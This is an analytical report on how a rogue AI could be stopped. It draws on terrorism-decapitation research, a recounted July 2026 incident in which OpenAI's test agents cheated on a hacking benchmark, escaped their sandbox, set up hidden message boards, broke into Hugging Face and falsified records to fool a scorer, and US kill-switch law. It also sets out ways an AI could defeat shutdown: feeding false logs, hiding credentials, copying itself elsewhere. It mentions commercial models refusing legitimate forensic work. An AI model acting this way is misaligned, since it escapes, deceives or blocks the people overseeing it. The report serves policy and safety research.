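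That article appeared in early March, too soon to show whether the cartel would split. The cartel's franchise-like structure gives regional leaders a base from which to seek the top position or act alone. Good Authority also cites research by the political scientist Charles Brockett on Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala, where removing leaders broke up large trafficking organisations, but the amount of trafficking either stayed stable or dipped and then recovered.

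### What helps a group recover

In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan (2014) theorises that bureaucracy and support from the surrounding community help some groups survive the loss of a leader. A group with written rules, administrative staff and a clear hierarchy can follow an established procedure when its leader dies. Older and larger groups are more likely to have these features, which would explain Jordan's results for age and size.

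Price argues that secrecy discourages terrorist leaders from creating such rules. Documents can help the police, and a well-trained deputy can become a rival. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to take over, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group's attempt to win power. Jordan replies that some groups accept these risks. Al-Qaida in Iraq, for example, kept detailed administrative records.

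The examples show that groups differ, but they are weak evidence of how much bureaucracy matters. Age and size are only rough proxies for bureaucracy, and Price found an effect of age but not of size. Price measured structure by whether a group had one leader or several and found that it made no significant difference, but admits that this measure was weak.

Groups also differ in how easily they can find a new leader. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with a complicated set of beliefs, lost more than 90% of its members during the 1990s after police arrested its leader. Drug cartels can offer money to whoever takes over. The cocaine industry carried on after a joint US and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. A leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection found that removing important cartel members had no effect on the drug trade.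 These cases suggest that it is realistic to assume cartels can find replacements, as simulations of the Dutch drug network did.

Local autonomy lets parts of a group continue without instructions from the centre. The United States launched 109 strikes on al-Qaida's leadership between 2001 and 2011, according to IMLebanon's *Decapitating terrorist groups very often backfires*, which describes Jordan's 2014 study. Attacks by the central organisation became less deadly, but those by its affiliates became deadlier, and the total number of attacks rose. According to a response to Jordan in War on the Rocks, bin Laden's death also had little impact on affiliates in the Sahel because he had limited control over them.

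It is hard to know what al-Qaida would have done without the strikes. Jordan identified the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as an important recruiting tool, so the wars, rather than the loss of leaders, could have increased attacks. Johnston doubts that decentralised groups are generally harder to defeat, because small cells that cannot communicate safely struggle to organise large attacks. Jordan accepts that a group forced to decentralise after losing its leader may be weaker, but expects a group that was already decentralised to cope better.

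The evidence on outside support is more direct. In Price's models, groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end than groups without them. Community support can have a similar effect. Israel killed two top Hamas leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. Jenna Jordan says that these and earlier killings increased support for Hamas, which won the Palestinian legislative elections in 2006. But Hamas also ran social services and schools, so the killings were not the only reason for its popularity.

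### Which explanations apply to software

Written rules help an armed group because its members cannot hand over everything they know. A young group may not have had time to establish rules or train deputies. A complete copy of an AI system does not need that time because it starts with everything the original had, so the age effect is probably a poor guide to AI. A new rogue deployment could still lack money, accounts and reliable access to machines, which may be a reason to act quickly.

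The comparison between armed groups and AI deployments is most misleading about succession. Price's estimate reflects how hard it is to replace a particular person, but any surviving copy of a model can replace a lost one. Removing the copy that coordinates the others would therefore probably do less lasting damage than removing a terrorist group's leader. Agents that share one hosted model are an exception as long as they have no other model to call.

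Whether parts of a rogue AI deployment can act on their own also depends on its architecture. A computer with its own copy of the model's weights resembles an al-Qaida affiliate that can plan its own attacks. Outside support could matter for AI too, if people pay for a system or protect it.

Other findings in this research depend on human feelings. A charismatic leader can hold a terrorist group together, and losing that leader can make members leave. A leader's death may also frighten possible successors or inspire others to seek revenge. Copies of a model have no obvious need for an inspiring leader, so defenders should not count on demoralising them, but defenders may also have less reason to fear creating a martyr. Johnston notes that followers and local people sometimes give governments the information they use to find leaders. It is unclear whether AI agents would report on each other.

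The violence in Mexico came largely from people competing for profitable territory. Copies of one model might have no such reason to fight each other, although they could still be harder to track separately than a single coordinated system. If people run the copies for profit, their rivalries, fears and loyalties become relevant again, and arresting those people could be as important as it was for botnets.

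## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident showed about stopping AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

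Defenders in the July 2026 OpenAI incident had to stop real AI agents, whereas botnets and armed groups are only analogies for a rogue AI. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the incident when they introduced their bill on July 23.

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said they had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was the right word because their behaviour went so far beyond what OpenAI intended. For shutdown, it matters more that OpenAI had started the agents itself, on its own computers, and did not know what they were doing.

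### Missed warnings

The first signs came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

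Stopping the run would probably have done little more than delay a test result for OpenAI, since no customers depended on the run. The usual reason for hesitating to shut down an AI is that people rely on it, but that doesn't explain the decision here.

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the shared service until it stopped working. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access, so it took the service offline, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Responders had found the message board a week earlier, but the leaders responsible for this response still did not understand the importance of the agents' messages to each other. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the end of July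 8, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board by a different method.

This is the closest the incident came to a botnet takedown, and regeneration took about a day after the tests resumed, compared with nine and a half months for Emotet. However, the agents came back only because OpenAI restarted the tests. The rebuild also left the main cause in place. The research model had trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later concluded that this training had probably made the model more likely to improvise such channels. Erasing the board deleted the agents' notes but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI kept running the model, which the agents could not have replaced themselves.

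### Two companies, each with half the picture

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents but does not know which model they used |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents in its own network and begin stopping the tests |
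| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about exposed credentials and discovers that its own models were involved |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems. It closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

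These measures protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which turned back to OpenAI's internal network between July 13 and 19. Hugging Face could not ask the developer to switch them off because it did not know who the developer was. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it was still unsure whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Hugging Face had no access to the model, and OpenAI, which did, had not recognised the danger that Hugging Face saw.

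OpenAI connected its own investigation to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Its July 19 alert was about its own network, and nothing at first linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two investigations were about the same incident. The exchange came 23 days after the alert of June 27.

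### An open-weight model for the defenders

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to examine a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. It used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, but the first models it tried refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish investigation from an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

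Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem using GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Defenders who rely on one hosted model also face a chokepoint, because its provider can block their work.

### Was there a central stop?

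The agents depended on models that OpenAI was serving, and OpenAI's published accounts do not describe any theft of the weights. Of the four architectures, this was the one in which a developer runs its own model. OpenAI could therefore have ended the agents' part in the attack at any time by stopping the models.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The agents that stopped included all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though this may be partly because the agents had found little that helped them cheat. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off the next day, so the partial stop weakened the attack but did not end it.

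OpenAI had also shown that it could stop a model once it recognised a problem. In a separate case that OpenAI described on July 20, the company paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

Stopping a leading agent would probably have achieved much less than stopping the model. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave out close to 20% of the assignments on the board on July 9, but only about 5% by July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the agents could replace a coordinator within days. Defenders could not rely on the agents to restrain each other either. Some refused to take part, and a few tried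 to stop the transfer of private data. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined it.

Shutting down the research model's family took OpenAI ten days, even though it controlled the computers, partly because it had to find every version that was still running. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on July 19. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model's family and locked its weights. OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25, then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

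METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) repeats its judgment from May that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. It also repeats that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or make it survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. The OpenAI incident is consistent with this, but it also shows how long agents can continue when nobody is actively investigating them. METR had assessed models from February and March, and expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

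### What the agents had outside OpenAI

The agents' access to other companies' services complicates the case for a central stop. In July updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used exposed credentials to enter an account on each of four outside services during the attack. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read information in the other two. They had also taken over a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and left software that carried out their commands on Hugging Face's servers.

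If OpenAI had stopped the models on July 11, that software would have remained with no model to direct it, like a computer infected with Conficker but cut off from the worm's operator. The accounts gave the agents storage and a route to the internet, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the agents were running a copy of their model there. A central stop would therefore have interrupted the attack, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the software and replace its credentials. No shutdown could have recovered the private data the agents had already copied.

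Agents can also leave behind material that helps other agents. On July 19, a different unreleased OpenAI model, working on a separate test, found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Stopping only the first model would not have removed that material.

The agents were also gaining more control over the systems that OpenAI relied on to watch them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they were able to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. If agents had used this kind of access to disable the monitoring or copy their own weights, OpenAI might have lost the ability to stop them from one central point. The evidence suggests that OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time during the incident if it had recognized the problem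 and decided to act, but it does not show that OpenAI would have kept this ability for much longer.

The agents also did not resist in ways that would make a shutdown difficult. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some of those records, but in the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An AI trying to keep running might hide from staff or prepare for a shutdown, and this incident can't show whether OpenAI would have stopped it.

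Most of what is known about the shutdown comes from OpenAI. The outside investigation focused on July 7–13, before OpenAI took action, and its agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and response. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents escape, because it became public only after the agents attacked a company that noticed. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. But nobody has published a count of similar escapes that developers stopped early or never detected.

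### OpenAI's new rules for pausing agents

OpenAI's main change was to make it easier to decide to stop. Its monitors now check models' actions and written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. These monitors had not covered the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that a severe alert is a false alarm.

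On June 27, the agents kept running because nobody decided they had to stop. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can rule out a real problem. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so if they had classified the alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause. In August, OpenAI was still developing the criteria for judging how serious different kinds of behaviour are.

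If both 30-minute targets are met, a pause comes about an hour after a monitor flags a problem. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines, so a pause within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent much of the damage. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, and the next one may look different.

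OpenAI is also building tools that would let staff stop all tests of a certain type, or all tests using a certain kind of agent, across the company. It plans to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Another system would end a test if staff do not answer a page within a short time. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

Automatic shutdown would have avoided the June 27 misjudgment, but only if the monitors had rated the activity as severe. False alarms would also interrupt harmless work more often, though waiting to shut a system down can disrupt much more. After the incident, OpenAI paused an important stage of training for the models it planned to release next, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

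## Stopping an AI that runs at a known site

An AI system is easiest to shut down when defenders know which data centre it is running in and no copy exists elsewhere, because stopping the machines in that building stops the whole system. The shutdown can still fail if nobody who can stop the machines does so in time.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined this case for the United States. Their white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab concludes that if US officials decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, they could not do so both quickly and lawfully. The analysis assumes that the AI cannot rapidly set itself up on other machines. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to do this, and that cutting the power would probably fail against an agent that could move before people detected it and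 issued an order. A shutdown at one site therefore works only if

time to detect + time to order + time to carry out < time to copy

Detection alone can take days. In July 2026, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind it, even though they were running on OpenAI's computers.

### Switches at several levels

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could stop an AI in a similar way, from the chips and buildings it needs to the software and networks through which it acts.

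Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to shut the AI down there. That party may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. It can usually act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or every machine in the building.

Broader measures do more collateral damage. If an agent is using 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, disconnecting those 100 affects nobody else, while cutting the building's power also stops the work on the other 9,900. But the narrow measure requires someone to know which 100 chips to disconnect. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that a criminal misusing a commercial model would be fairly easy to block with narrow measures, such as restricting the criminal's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's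 knowledge may require several broad measures, which more parties have to coordinate.

Broad measures are likely to become more damaging. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that its adoption is outpacing safeguards. A data centre running a rogue agent could also be running software that a water company or hospital needs that day.

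Before ordering a shutdown, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. Even with full legal authority, they would need to know, for example, whom to call at the data centre at night. They would also need a way to check that the measure had worked.

### Six rungs from monitoring to the power grid

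Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
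| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
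| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computing power outside the United States |

Transit providers carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges are places where networks connect. A colocation operator runs a data centre where other companies rent space or capacity.

The first two steps have already shown weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and cases where agents acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about.

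Defenders need only one rung to work. If each of the first five independently had a one-in-five chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases. Colgan and colleagues argue, however, that the failures would be related if the AI were working against its operators. In their account, the earlier rungs fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could produce any of these situations by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge. False monitoring data could defeat several rungs at once, since anyone who believed the data would see no reason to act.

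The odds are also worse within the fifth rung, because defenders must close every network path. If a site had ten paths and defenders had a 95% chance of closing each one in time, they would close all ten only about 60% of the time. The colocation operator might be able to disconnect the machines inside its building, but that would depend on the same company as the fourth rung.

Officials would want to cut grid power in only a fairly narrow range of situations. If the developer can stop the model, officials don't need the utility. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, they might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues focus on the cases in between, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut down the software.

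They list five ways an order to cut the power could fail in such a case, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The machines can be hard to find because even identifiable hardware may not have been identified yet. The sites that could run an AI are also smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it.

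### Data centres that keep running without the grid

Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Incidents in and around Virginia show the scale of this backup capacity. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that data centres in Loudoun County ran on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025 after a fire knocked out the substation serving them. When a power line failed outside Washington, data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. The event was twice the size of a similar one in 2024.

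Waiting for the generators to run out of fuel is a slow way to stop a rogue agent, which could keep working for several days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only hours to spread between its machines.

Backup power also makes the sixth rung depend on the fourth. The data centre's operator controls the generators. If it is willing to turn them off, it could turn off the servers instead. If it refuses or nobody can reach it, the generators will probably start when the grid supply is cut. Cutting the supply is therefore most useful against a site with little or no backup, or as pressure on an operator who does not want to pay for days of diesel.

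Some data centres barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. Their announced capacity totals about 10.6 gigawatts, an average of almost 0.9 gigawatts each. A utility could not turn off the main supply at such a site, and even if that supply failed, this might not shut the site down. In July 2026, a smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators.

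Grid operators may not know how a site will respond to losing grid power. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that a working group at NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that some data centres do not share enough information about their shifts to backup power. NERC also complained of a general lack of information on how data centres operate. An official who ordered a disconnection might have to wait to find out how long the backup lasts.

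Sudden changes in demand can also cause trouble for other customers. When the 3.1 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid near Washington, lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, and the grid took 11 minutes to settle. Most single sites use much less power than that, and a utility could reduce the supply gradually if it had time. Still, it might reasonably want to study the effects before disconnecting a large data centre, which would add to the delay.

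### One agent and several owners

Colgan and colleagues illustrate their argument with an agent built on a leading developer's closed model. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights for private use, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware.

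Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

The data-centre operator could stop the agent by turning off the leased machines, without help from the developer. But the operator may know little about what its customers run, and would have to learn about the problem from someone else, perhaps a hospital that had traced an intrusion back to the building.

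The operator would then probably ask its customer, the firm, which would look at its logs and see nothing wrong. The developer could confirm that it had licensed the model but could not stop the agent or inspect what the firm had done with it. If the hospital was mistaken and the operator turned off the machines anyway, the operator might have broken its contract with the firm, so it could reasonably wait for a court order. The court would want evidence from the same parties who disagreed about what was happening.

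The agent can gain several days even if all of these parties behave reasonably, because each has a different part of the information and a different reason to be careful. The utility is even further from the problem, since it supplies the whole building and has no relationship with the firm or the developer.

The companies could reduce this delay by agreeing on terms in advance. A licence could require the firm to accept remote shutdown by the developer, or a lease could let the data-centre operator disconnect machines after a defined kind of warning without first proving the warning correct. Firms that handle confidential data might refuse such terms, and remote shutdown would give an attacker another system to target.

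Turning off the machines would not remove the agent's credentials at several hundred organisations, which would have to find and cancel them. The weights would also remain on the firm's storage, so the firm could restart the agent by mistake if it still trusted its logs. In botnet terminology, the operator would have contained the agent, but the firm would still have to neutralise it.

### Emergency powers that already exist

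The US government already has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress created them for different problems. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, gives the Secretary of Energy authority over the temporary operation of the electricity system in emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes it as a power to order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or emergency, whereas stopping a rogue AI would require disconnecting the site where it runs.

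The Energy Department has interpreted emergencies broadly. It used section 202(c) for the Campbell power plant in Michigan after state and federal regulators had decided that the grid did not need the plant. A government might try to stretch the law similarly to cover a rogue AI, but the legality of such an order would be uncertain, and a utility might wait for a court ruling before obeying.

Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July on the closest recent use of emergency powers. The Energy Department had allowed Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator whose area runs from Montana to Louisiana, to make data centres switch to their own backup generators during a heat wave. Between May and July the department issued six such authorisations for another grid operator, PJM Interconnection. These cases show that the government can get data centres off the grid within days, but the aim was almost the opposite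 of a shutdown: to avoid blackouts while keeping the data centres running.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that grid disconnection is a weak fallback. Court action may be too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking hospitals.

An order to the developer can work much faster when the developer runs the model. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The restriction ended later that month, and Anthropic restored the models. Export law gave the government a way to cut off access, but it was poorly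 suited to the purpose and affected many users whom the government had not meant to cut off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal on November 12.

The act would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It would cover a company that operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Companies that operate or provide a system only for personal,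 academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

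The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, but would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" would also count. The bill defines this much more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, since it includes any case in which a covered system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore issue an order while the company still had control.

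A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would help investigators, but it means the order would stop the model without deleting it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would remain in force during that time, so a mistaken shutdown could last about a week before the department decided. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

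Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that had just reached the $500 million revenue threshold, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from the system. The largest AI companies could afford to hold out for longer, although investors and customers would see a fine of that size as a sign that something was seriously wrong.

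Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is reasonable for learning lessons but far too slow for an emergency, so the government would have to rely on earlier warnings from the company, victims or government agencies.

The act would probably not cover much of the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe. It would cover the developer if the developer were large enough, but the developer has no technical control over the agent. The mid-sized firm could stop the agent but might fall outside the act, because it might not earn $500 million from the agent or offer it to anyone else. The definition does not include the data-centre operator. Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule, which might close part of this gap.

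It is also unclear whether the bill covers models in testing. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released to customers. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents left its controlled environment, but Congress could avoid that dispute by clarifying the text.

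The bill deliberately omits open-weight models. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, Lieu thinks the bill as written would not affect them, because a company cannot fix a model after releasing it for anyone to download. He did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

### Other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list the House bill, Senate bill 5417, and legislation from Representative Kean among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. Some of the proposals would also let government officials order a company to use one.

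California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, that asks experts to consider an emergency shutoff for AI, along with independent audits. The order does not yet require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced four advisers, including the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The proposals under consideration would require AI companies to develop an emergency shutoff and to accept independent assessors inside the company. Those assessors could help with a shutdown because they might notice a problem that the company had missed or did not want to act on.

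Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. A British switch could stop a model running in a British data centre, but British officials could not directly control the American companies and sites that run many of the strongest models. The United States would have the same problem with a model running abroad.

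### Deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out

The bill's sponsors argue mainly that no law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they cite the Hugging Face attack and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models as evidence that the government needs a clearer process. They also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to release them faster and sell them for more sensitive uses.

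The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. This is too strong as a general claim, since companies can already turn off the models they run. But a switch that reaches many important services at once would be an attractive target for attackers, and an official could use it by mistake. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the more ordinary concern that a government order could cut businesses off from a model they rely on.

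Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it is still dangerously unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill gives the decision to one official but is less clear on the other two questions. Its broad definition of loss of control leaves that official to judge which unintended goals are serious enough to justify an order.

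Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Their scenario supports this, because after an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, someone would still have to work out which machines to turn off, give the developer control of the firm's agent, and stop the data centre's generators.

H.R. 9917 partly answers this criticism. It would require specific technical capabilities and have the department publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days and verify that companies had obeyed its orders. For a company that runs its own model, those provisions deal with implementation. They could also save time, because the department could issue an order without first going to court. The criticism is much stronger for data-centre landlords, network companies and utilities, because the bill gives them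 no specific duties.

The bill does not explicitly require even the companies it covers to test the switch before an emergency order. The department would check compliance after such an order, and it might be able to require earlier tests by rule. Without regular tests, a company could sincerely report that it could shut down a model and then find, as OpenAI did in July, that it needed ten days to locate and stop every version.

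## Stopping an AI whose copies run in many places

Turning off a data centre stops an AI only if no copy is running elsewhere. When copies run at hundreds of sites, defenders must find and stop each one or cut off something all the copies need. Botnets posed the same problem, but an AI copy differs from a bot in what it can do without instructions and in the hardware it needs.

A bot that loses contact with its operator mostly waits, but a copy of a capable model running as an agent can choose a new target or change its plan. If defenders shut down a coordinating copy, the others may lose accounts or information they needed, but each can still decide what to do next. This makes a group of AI copies less likely to have a chokepoint.

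Hardware requirements favour the defenders. A bot such as Emotet, which infected 1.6 million machines, is a small program that runs on almost any computer. A leading AI model needs specialised chips. These cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand for them exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of studies by a research group that tracks trends in AI. Very few home or office computers could run such a model. If a rogue AI could run in only a few thousand places, and governments knew where they were, controlling those places might stop it even though it had no central server.

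### Chips as a chokepoint

The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that near-term AI progress depends on chips made in a few dozen highly advanced factories. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These two governments therefore have legal authority over roughly four fifths of that computing power.

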